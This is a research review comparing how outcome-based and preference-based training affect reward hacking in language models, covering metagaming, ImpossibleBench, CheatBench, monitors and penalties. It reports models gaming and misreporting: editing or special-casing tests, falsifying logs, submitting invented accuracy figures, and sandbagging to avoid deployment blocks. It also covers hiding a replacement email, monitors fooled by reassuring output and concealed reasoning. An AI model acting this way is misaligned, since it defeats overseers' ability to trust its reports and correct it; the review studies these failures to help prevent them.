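*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) provides evidence of what later training does by comparing the late o3 checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training. "Metagaming" is OpenAI's term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in front of the model. The table shows the share of samples with metagaming and the share with misaligned actions.

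| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In the log test, bad behavior and reasoning about graders both nearly disappeared. The reasoning may really be gone, or the model may have learned not to write it down, and OpenAI can't yet tell which. In the impossible coding task, which tests whether a model falsely claims to have finished, reasoning about graders hardly changed. In the last test, the model learns that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as a block on its deployment. Both metagaming and deliberate underperformance became more common there, although OpenAI describes such cases as rare.

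These figures don't isolate the effect of preference training, because alignment training can include other methods. Metagaming also differs from reward-seeking, because a model may reason about oversight and then ignore what the grader wants, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of their study.

Metagaming had increased during the earlier capabilities training, and longer reasoning did not explain the increase. Yet OpenAI observed very little successful cheating across the training environments in that period. Attention to graders can evidently grow even when training seldom rewards exploits.

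*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a LessWrong post, compares the same models on a trivial task. The task is to give one kind of number, but a line of metadata hints that a different kind will earn the reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either the earlier checkpoint or the released o3, across many wordings of the instructions. It sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that following the hint would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning.

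Commenters on the post disagreed about why the released model did better. One thought it had improved mostly for the right reasons, since OpenAI probably didn't train it on tasks like this one. Another objected that o3 still cheats in actual use and avoids some bad behavior because it recognizes alignment tests. Either way, alignment training reduced the behavior without eliminating it.

### Evidence that training can remove a tendency

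The best evidence that training removes shortcuts is good behavior that spreads well beyond the training tasks. OpenAI researchers supplemented their usual reinforcement learning with a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness about reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered areas such as reward hacking, deception and sycophancy. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking.

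A reward-seeking model might do well on many benchmarks by recognizing them as tests. But the researchers also found that harmful fine-tuning was less able to erode the new traits, which is harder to explain by test recognition. If the training had only hidden bad tendencies, a little harmful training should presumably have brought them back.

Khursheed and colleagues also found that some effects of character training persisted. After the training that rewarded harmful answers, the original gpt-oss-20b lied more on a test of honesty, but the character-trained models lied only slightly more than before. They think earlier studies may have found character training durable because the reinforcement learning that followed it did not reward the opposite behavior. RLVR does reward the opposite behavior whenever a verifier accepts exploits.

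When Denison's team retrained a model from their 2024 flattery experiment to avoid the milder exploits, the model tampered with its reward code less often but did not stop.

Hu and colleagues try to remove shortcuts more directly. When a monitor detects a cheat, their method confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The deletion prevented kinds of cheating that the monitors could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. What a model learns from detectable and undetectable cheating must therefore overlap to some extent, at least in the small models and with the simple monitors they used.

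### Telling removal from concealment

Testing whether chat training removed exploits requires information that the training grader did not have. ImpossibleBench provides it because researchers can measure cheating by counting passes, without asking a judge to recognize it. If chat training had removed exploits, the true rate of cheating would fall along with the rate that judges flag, whereas if it had only selected for hidden exploits, the flagged rate would fall much further than the true one.

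Researchers would also have to test the model in settings that resemble its outcome training, with tools, test files and long tasks. In the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a coding template alone brought out behavior that did not appear in response to ordinary questions. A fair comparison would include a model that never received the bad training, because an odd prompt might cause bad answers by itself.

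Højmark and colleagues' method could be applied before and after chat training to test whether that training removes reward-seeking or only hides it. If chat training had removed the tendency from the late o3 checkpoint, both copies would keep their promises, whatever the documents told them about the grader. If it had only taught the model that graders reward honesty, the released model would normally keep its promises, but a copy that learned the opposite about its grader would break them again. The study covers only o3 checkpoints from before safety training, so it doesn't show which of these happens.

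There is a hint of this in the original gpt-oss-120b, which still showed the 33-point gap in the grader's favor after OpenAI's pre-release safety training. However, nobody has published the gap from before that training, and the choice was between coding styles, which involves no dishonesty.

A change in behavior after a prompt change is weaker evidence, as Hoang (2026) shows in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*. Hoang told GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, that a chess game would measure its ability. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final message. After Hoang added a file that defined the model's own ability as its own thinking, the model did not use the engine in any of five further attempts. The definition clarified both what the user wanted and what a grader would reward, so a model optimizing only for its grade and a model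 that had misinterpreted the request would both have stopped using the engine.

Measuring a model's internal activity might help where its behavior and written reasoning are ambiguous. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Such a monitor is useful only if developers keep it out of the reward. OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning or internal signals may only make it better at avoiding detection.

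## Whether outcome-trained models exploit more than chat-tuned ones

If the thesis is right, a model should exploit its tasks more often after RLVR than before it, and the increase should be largest on tasks like those in its outcome training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found both patterns in open models, but no two of the models they compared differ only in the type of reward.

### Before and after reasoning training

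Three of the eight settings in their study involve coding. Two use the programming problems with one wrong test, in an easy and a hard version. In the third, the model has to complete several tasks and save the answers, but one task is to summarize an article whose file is empty. The model can read the script that will check its work, which checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. An invented summary passes, and the researchers count it as gaming.

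The other five settings need no code:

- A customer-service bot can withhold its rating link from angry customers.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it.
- A sales agent can log an invalid sale to reach its quota.
- One multiple-choice test gives the most points for a wrong answer.
- Another gives high reward for a misaligned action.

In the first two, the researchers count only differences in behavior. If a bot forgets the link equally often with friendly and angry customers, it scores zero.

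The study compared four pairs of models, in which the second was made from the first by reasoning training: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. Gaming became more common in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The increase was smallest for OLMo, at 32%, and next smallest for DeepSeek, at 56%. OLMo's starting model had already been trained on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so it may have picked up some of their behavior before its own reinforcement learning began.

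Averaged over the models, gaming increased in seven of the eight settings. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings, to about four times the starting rate, and 43% in the others. Such a gap would follow from the thesis, because special-casing a test can earn the reward in RLVR on code. A verifier for math or code never rewards a model for hiding a rival's email, so any increase in that setting must come from generalization.

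Both figures are relative, however, and a low starting rate makes a relative increase look large. For example, a rise from 2% to 8% is a 300% increase but adds only 6 percentage points, while a rise from 30% to 43% is a 43% increase and adds 13.

Better coding skills could also explain part of the gap. To game the programming problems, a model has to pass every test, including the correct ones. Suppose a model tries to satisfy the wrong test in 20% of its attempts, but can write code that passes the other tests only 25% of the time. If the two are independent, it games 5% of problems. If training raises its success on the other tests to 80%, the gaming rate more than triples to 16%, even though the model tries to cheat no more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models couldn't game complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file, because they had trouble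 making progress in them.

### What else changed in those models

Some of the models also had reinforcement learning from reward models, and OLMo's final training combined RLVR with direct preference optimization. If preference training penalizes visible exploits, this extra training should have limited the increase in gaming, and RLVR alone would have produced a larger one. But the extra training could have caused part of the increase if models also learn to game preference graders. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it measures each model only before and after all of the training combined.

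The researchers also cannot tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that reasoning training reinforced and how much from the style of reasoning it produces. They had no access to the training environments of the leading commercial models, so they could not look there for reinforced exploits. Models with reasoning training more often mentioned facts that made gaming possible, for instance that they could score well without knowing the task. The earlier models may have relied on the same facts without writing them down.

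In another experiment, they varied how much six commercial models reasoned before acting, without changing the models' training. All six gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Longer reasoning may therefore increase gaming a little by itself. But the two Claude models gamed at their highest or joint-highest rates with reasoning switched off, so the amount of reasoning does not consistently explain gaming.

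### A model that had only verifier training

DeepSeek's R1-Zero avoids one of these problems because it was trained without a preference grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared it with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but was later trained mainly on demonstrations. R1-Zero exploited the tasks 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for V3.

The tasks are multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up a program, and all of them have honest solutions. Fixed rules identify exploits from the record of commands and file changes, so the results don't depend on a model's judgment. In one task, R1-Zero had to train a machine-learning model and report the model's accuracy. It read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script never loaded the trained model. It then submitted made-up but plausible accuracy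 figures with an empty model file.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in all their training after the base model. R1-Zero had RLVR, but it also lacked the demonstrations of good behavior that V3 was trained on. The gap could therefore arise because R1-Zero learned to exploit during RLVR or because V3 learned not to from demonstrations. Testing their shared base model would help separate these explanations. If it already exploited 14% of tasks, R1-Zero's training would not have raised the rate.

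The exact figures also need some caution, because V3's rates on individual task types, which range from 0.4% to 0.8%, are hard to reconcile with the sample size. Thaman ran ten instances of each task type, with six steps each, so a single exploit among those 60 steps would be about 1.7%.

Thaman finds the same pattern at other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a chat model, exploited 0.9% of tasks, while its reasoning models ranged from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash exploited 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. For Anthropic, Thaman compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9%, and treats the older model as the one trained more heavily with reinforcement learning for reasoning. But Sonnet 4.5 can also reason at length and presumably had a lot of outcome training. Anthropic may have lowered the rate by fixing some of its training environments between the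 two releases.

### What developers say about the cause

The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the older model, says that the model sometimes special-cased tests in agentic coding. It usually tried several general solutions first, but after repeated failures it sometimes returned the values the tests expected or changed the tests to match its code's output. Anthropic attributes this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing missed the behavior, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, and Anthropic partly reduced it before release.

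This is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of finished models, because Anthropic could inspect the training itself. The system card does not identify which reward caused the exploits, but returning a test's expected values is useful mainly when a program runs the test. The model also often added a comment naming the test it was special-casing, so a grader reading the code would almost certainly have noticed the exploit.

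Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had preference training, but this did not prevent the special-casing. For the preference data that the system card describes in detail, Anthropic generated responses to prompts of varying harmfulness and preferred those that broke fewer of its policies or, if none broke any, those that were more helpful. These comparisons gave graders no chance to penalize an edited test file. The case therefore supports the claim about outcome rewards but doesn't test whether preference training would have penalized the exploit.

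According to *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has since reported rolling back a training run in which agents had learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. A test suite can't measure honesty, so the reward probably came from a grader that read the responses. Developers have thus reported exploits of both kinds of grader. The exploits differ as the thesis would predict, since the coding reward led models to special-case tests and the honesty reward led them to write text that looked honest.

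### Large differences among outcome-trained models

Outcome training is now so common that it cannot by itself explain why some models cheat much more than others. *ImpossibleBench* offers one comparison that supports the claim that outcome-trained models exploit more. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, passed only 13 times on 349 software problems with contradictory tests, across two set-ups. If it tried each problem once per set-up, it cheated about 2% of the time. In the set-up with more tools, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the same problems and o3 on 49%.

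GPT-5 and o3 are also better programmers than GPT-4.1, and *ImpossibleBench* reports that more capable models generally cheated more. But among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The task and the instructions can matter as much as the model. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software problems when one test had a wrong expected value, but on only 2.9% of short programming problems with the same kind of flaw. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt. A strict prompt telling it to stop and explain if a test was flawed reduced the rate to 1%. With the strict prompt, o3 cheated 33% of the time. Letting models flag the task for a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the software problems from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

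Models also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy software problems than on those of hard ones. Honest work never passes the tests in either case, so this difference is not evidence against the argument that models cheat more when honest work rarely succeeds. In this benchmark, models can understand the code well enough to cheat more quickly on easy problems.

*CheatBench*, from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten kinds of work and plants a shortcut in most of them. In one task, the model has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is acceptable, but trying to read the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails. Unlike *ImpossibleBench*, *CheatBench* avoids obviously impossible tasks, so a model has no reason to think the task is broken and try to repair it.

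Across nine current agents, the average cheating rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. The table gives percentages for six of the nine in some of the categories.

| Agent | All ten categories | Software engineering | Mathematical research | Creative writing | Board games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 0 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 0 | 90 | 35 | 25 |
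| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 0 | 95 | 100 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | 68 | 52 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 5 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 15 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Developers don't publish full training recipes for most of these agents, but all of them almost certainly had substantial outcome training. The sevenfold difference between the first and the last must therefore come largely from something else, such as the quality of the verifiers, the amount of training against cheating or the software the agent works through. The software can have a large effect. When Phan and colleagues replaced Meta's own agent software with a general-purpose alternative, the average rate for its model Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, but the same change hardly affected GPT-6 Astra.

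The software engineering results fit the thesis poorly. Verifiers are most common in coding, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw the largest increases there. In *CheatBench*, however, the nine agents cheated on an average of only 22% of software tasks, the lowest figure for any of the nine categories that count cheating attempts. GPT-6 Sol never cheated on these tasks, although it cheated on every creative-writing task by reading another candidate's story. The software category counts only attempts to look up the existing fix, for instance in the repository's version history. Developers know about that exploit and may have blocked it or penalized it in training. If so, better verifiers could have reduced cheating in coding without reducing it elsewhere. The categories also differ in how tempting and how clearly forbidden the shortcut is, so comparisons between them are rough.

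The tenth category, sycophancy, measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimates toward the user's opinions or financial interests. Grok 4.7 scored 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10, although their rates in most other categories differed widely. This fits the suggestion that flattery and test tampering are separate tendencies, at least in these two models.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less on matched tasks than newer models from the same companies. They found fewer of the planted clues and acted less often on those they found. Lower ability can explain why they found fewer clues, but it doesn't as easily explain why they acted on them less often. Outcome training has probably grown between these generations, which would fit the thesis that it favors exploits, but many other things have changed too. The earlier models also weren't reliably honest, since GPT-5 cheated 95% of the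 time on the photograph task, although Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much smaller differences in its cybersecurity tests, which ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the stronger models were not more likely to cheat, and that AISI thinks training and alignment matter more than raw ability. That is plausible, but comparing five finished models can't show which part of the training is responsible.

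### When reinforcement learning fails to produce exploits

Even training that rewards exploits doesn't always produce a model that cheats. *Investigating reward hacking* describes how the research group EleutherAI struggled to create such models. The team built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own flawed verifier that would accept it, and a secure verifier checked whether the solution worked. The team then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters against the flawed verifiers.

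The models learned to exploit the flawed verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two verifiers' scores, which served as the measure of cheating, grew five times more slowly than the reward. Even this gap overstates the cheating, because some of it came from genuine attempts that were wrong but passed the flawed verifiers' incomplete tests.

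The team suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize cheating from one coding problem to another. To investigate, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b both found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, gpt-oss-20b still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%.

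EleutherAI presents the link to the reinforcement learning result as speculation. The fine-tuning used a larger Qwen model than the reinforcement learning runs did, and the team had not yet trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning. The design of the problems may also have contributed. There were 26 kinds of exploit across 750 problems, so each kind would work on only about 29 problems if the kinds were evenly distributed. A smaller Qwen 3 model did learn to cheat in the experiments by Wong and colleagues, where a single exploit worked on every problem. The analysis by Li and colleagues predicts this difference, since an exploit spreads more easily when it works on many tasks.

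### The comparison that would isolate the reward

A direct test would start with one base model and one set of coding tasks. Researchers would train one copy against a verifier that runs the tests, and another against a preference grader that reads the code without knowing whether it passed. Both copies would have the same tools, training algorithm and number of attempts. The researchers would then count exploits on new tasks, using records that neither grader had seen.

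None of these studies ran that experiment. Thaman's comparison comes closest in its choice of models, but DeepSeek's two models differ in much more than the grader. Wong and colleagues used one starting model and one set of tasks, but their monitors subtracted penalties from a verifier's reward. Their results show how well such a penalty works but don't show what a model would learn from preferences alone. Wen and colleagues also changed the reward and kept the tasks the same, but in their programming experiment both rewards came from tests.

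If the thesis is right, the copy trained against the verifier would use more visible exploits, such as special-cased tests, especially on hard tasks. If preference training mainly teaches concealment, the preference-trained copy would make up the difference with exploits its grader couldn't recognize. The researchers would have to count visible and hidden exploits separately to tell these outcomes apart. They could also vary what the preference grader sees, from only the final message to the full record of commands.

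A third copy should receive random rewards, to show whether exploits become more common even when they earn no extra reward. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Python code became more common under random rewards.

The copies would probably also end up with different coding skills, which affect both how much a model needs an exploit and whether it can carry one out. A fair comparison would therefore use saved versions of each copy that honestly solve about the same share of new problems. It would also need several base models, because a team that used only Qwen 3 might find little cheating under either grader and wrongly conclude that the type of reward makes no difference.

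## Whether the fault lies in checking outcomes or in checking them badly

Nobody has trained matched copies of a model, one against a verifier and the other against a preference grader, but researchers have run a narrower experiment, replacing a lax grader with a stricter one and keeping everything else the same. It bears on a disagreement about why RLVR reinforces exploits. One explanation is that the grader doesn't check the model's method, which implies that any outcome-only reward invites cheating. The other is that the checks are faulty, which implies that a sound check would leave nothing to exploit. The working-days task gives the second explanation some support, because six new pairs of dates would defeat the special-casing even though the verifier would still test only the function's output.

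### Rules that only list the examples

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, with details such as the color of their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a general rule that explains the labels. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A proper answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car, while a shortcut is just to state that train0 goes east and train1 goes west.

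The ordinary check applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and compares the labels, so both the red-car rule and the list pass. The stricter check first renames every object, so that train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but keeps colors and other properties the same. The red-car rule still gives the right labels, but the list fails because it uses the old names. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check and fails the stricter one. Both checks are outcome-only because they test the answer, not how the model reached it.

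Each model got one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, which covered 20 levels of difficulty. The last column shows how many of the hardest 250 puzzles the model solved with a real rule.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
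| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models | 0 each | 1–7% |

None of the eight models listed as having no RLVR took a shortcut, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models with RLVR. But they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts. OLMo 3 had RLVR and took none, although OLMo 3.1, which had more of it, took 13. The link with difficulty is clearer, since more than 90% of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the puzzles, where models less often succeed honestly.

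Some shortcuts were disguised. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a rule, but it classified a train as eastbound if it contained any of several cars listed by name. A rater skimming the answer could easily take this for a real rule, but it fails as soon as the names change. A better outcome check can therefore catch an exploit that a preference grader might miss.

To find out whether the check itself causes shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model that had not yet had RLVR. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary check and the other using the stricter one, with a maximum of 10 points. In the copy trained on the ordinary check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250 of 500. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the stricter score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. The gap stayed near zero in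 the copy trained on the stricter check.

This is good evidence that the fault lies in checking outcomes badly, because neither grader considered method and only one produced shortcuts. But the evidence comes from one run with each grader, on one kind of puzzle. The gap also measures only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead list each eastbound train by its combination of colors and lengths, which would pass after renaming even though it is still a list rather than a general rule. Testing the answer on new trains would catch most such lists.

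### When faulty tests do little harm

Not every faulty check makes a model worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python tasks, with five runs for each of two test sets. The original set had about three tests per task, and the other replaced these with about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. Zhang's audit found real bugs in about half of the wrongly rewarded programs, while the rest reflected quirks of the test suites. Yet on new tasks, the two groups of models finished only 0.2 points apart. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and in two other small models it stayed flat or declined.

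The likely reason is that no single trick worked across tasks. In the largest category of errors, Zhang found 55 wrong programs, all different, and no signs of deliberate cheating. In the train puzzles, by contrast, listing the examples works every time. This fits Li and colleagues' analysis, in which shared exploits spread more easily than scattered ones. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, where a common exploit might still emerge.

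Developers can look for such faults before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The flags predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means running it on many generated inputs to find answers that it wrongly accepts. For example, a verifier might treat text that a program prints as proof that the program works. Zhang also cites an audit by Rajan, which found that 25–28.5% of the tasks examined in two public coding benchmarks accepted at least one wrong solution.

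### When the checker is a model

Stricter rules also have drawbacks. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that rule-based math verifiers reject correct answers in unexpected formats, while model-based verifiers are vulnerable to reward hacking. For open-ended questions, developers can usually use only model-based verifiers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a grader of this kind, which falls between a verifier and a preference rater. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A model judge marks whether the response meets each one, and the reward is the weight of the criteria marked as met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the judge credits the first two, the reward is 0.8.

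The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger gpt-oss-120b in another, with all other settings the same. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the responses, but its grades were not used in training. On the original model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields.

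Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Requiring all three to reject a credit makes this a cautious estimate.

| Judge used in training | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
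| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, confirmed the difference. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

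The strong judge gave about one-seventh as many wrong credits, but it made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit for criteria with several parts when the response met only some of the parts. They also credited claims the response never quite made, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point the criterion required.

The rubrics were a second problem. The panel compared the original model's responses with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors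 or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on the cause as correlational, and they ran each setting only once. Still, their results separate two faults in checking: a judge may misapply its standard, or the standard may leave out something that matters. Replacing the weak judge reduced the first fault and roughly halved the decline in overall quality. Even a judge that applied these rubrics perfectly would have kept rewarding padded answers. The judge read every response in full, but that did not protect against padding that the rubric gave it little reason to mark down.

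### Adding a penalty for cheating

Some developers keep the outcome check and add a judgment of how the model behaved. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares several ways of doing this. It uses an earlier version of the coding environment that Wong and colleagues used, in which Qwen3-4B can redefine the function that runs the tests. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of attempts. It discovered the loophole within about 100 steps in every run and afterwards exploited it in 79% of test attempts. When the researchers removed the loophole and trained the model again, the rate stayed near zero.

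Closing the loophole is enough to stop this exploit, but developers often don't know which loopholes exist. The researchers therefore left it open and tried three interventions, running each version three times. A penalty subtracted 3 points, the value of a pass, from attempts that a monitor flagged. Screening dropped flagged attempts from the training update. Inoculation prompting encouraged exploits during training but not at test time, in the hope that the model would not cheat without encouragement.

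The monitors were perfect labels, degraded versions of those labels, Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, and a probe (a small classifier that works on the model's internal activity).

| Monitor | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | about 0% exploits | 0.9% exploits |
| Probe | 0% exploits | 1 of 3 runs learned the exploit |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no run above 20% exploits | 2 of 3 runs learned the exploit |

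With perfect labels, both penalties and screening produced models that solved more problems than the model trained without the loophole. The researchers had not expected this and could not fully explain it. Less accurate monitors reduced coding ability more, because they also penalized or discarded legitimate solutions. At equal accuracy, screening left coding scores 2.3 points higher than penalties did, but it was worse at preventing exploits. Inoculation prompting protected only partially, with results that varied widely between runs, and the prompt that protected best also reduced coding ability the most.

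Screening with perfect labels still left some exploits because the labels marked an attempt as cheating only if the solution failed the real tests. A correct solution that also replaced the test function counted as honest and stayed in the update. *Steering RL Training* reports that such attempts kept increasing. In models trained without any intervention, they made up another 14% of responses. Even a flawless check of the solution would give these attempts full reward.

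Penalties can fail as well. In one run, the labels were 90% accurate and the exploit spread anyway. It earned 0.8 points on average, while an ordinary wrong answer earned 0.5 for correct formatting. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the exploit's average reward to −0.1:

0.9 × (3.5 − 4) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.1

But a larger penalty also does more damage when it falls on honest work by mistake.

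The later study by Wong and colleagues, which used ten runs per setting, is less encouraging. With a simple penalty from a probe or a model judge, most runs still learned the exploit. Four judges had performed about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy as the model adapted. With the least capable judge, cheating solutions more often came with explanations and reassuring output, and that judge's accuracy fell by 43% over three runs. The other three judges' accuracy on the same responses fell by 30–34%, although none had been used in that training. A second judge may therefore offer less protection than developers expect.

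Using easier problems also made runs less likely to learn the exploit. Without any monitor, all the runs on the hardest problem set learned it, compared with 60% on the easiest. The argument about outcome-only rewards predicts this difference.

Wong and colleagues then applied these findings to a medical chat task with a deliberately biased reward. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion. Combining a stronger judge, a lower flagging threshold and easier problems reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the bias, and did not hurt performance. The researchers still warn that monitoring does not replace careful design of the training tasks.

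In these experiments, the penalty applies to the attempt that cheats. Khursheed and colleagues mixed a constitution reward into coding training, but it scored answers to separate questions and did not reduce cheating.

Exploits can also be reduced without changing the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a KL penalty only to the model's predictions for the words of the prompt, which is meant to keep training from changing how the model represents the task. Exploit rates stayed under 3% on three tasks where standard training produced rates of up to 100%. The exploits would still have earned the reward, so the result is evidence that a model does not have to learn whatever its grader rewards.

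### Penalties for skipping the reasoning

In the medical questions that Tarek and Beheshti used, a model can choose the right option without giving the reasoning that the prompt asks for. An answer key cannot detect this, however accurate it is. Their reward combines three parts:

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the proper format, 0 for a wrong answer in the proper format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. The answer penalty applies when the reasoning section closely resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applies when the model writes too much before the reasoning section begins.

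The table compares models trained with and without the two penalties. The unfamiliar questions come from a different benchmark.

| Model and questions | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, familiar | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, unfamiliar | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, familiar | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
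| Llama 3.2 3B, unfamiliar | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties helped Qwen on both sets, but Llama became slightly worse on unfamiliar questions. Each figure comes from only 200 questions, and some of the accuracy differences are well within the reported error. Tarek and Beheshti also counted violations with the same rules they used for the penalties, so a model that filled its reasoning section with irrelevant medical text would avoid the penalty and appear honest in the results.

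In a separate survey, 15 people chose the penalized Llama's answers more than five times as often as the original model's. The original had none of this training, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

The answer penalty applies to the model's written reasoning. Developers generally avoid grading this reasoning because a model may learn to keep signs of cheating out of it while continuing to cheat.

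### Exploits that leave the result unchanged

A better check can remove an exploit only if the exploit's result differs from that of honest work in a way a program can test.

| Conduct | Would a better check of the result remove the reward? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the tests | yes | new inputs at grading time |
| Listing examples in place of a rule | yes | renamed objects or new examples |
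| Replacing the test function to pass a wrong solution | yes | tests that the model's code cannot change |
| Replacing the test function but solving the task | no | a penalty for the replacement |
| Copying the original fix from the version history | no | blocked access or a review of commands |
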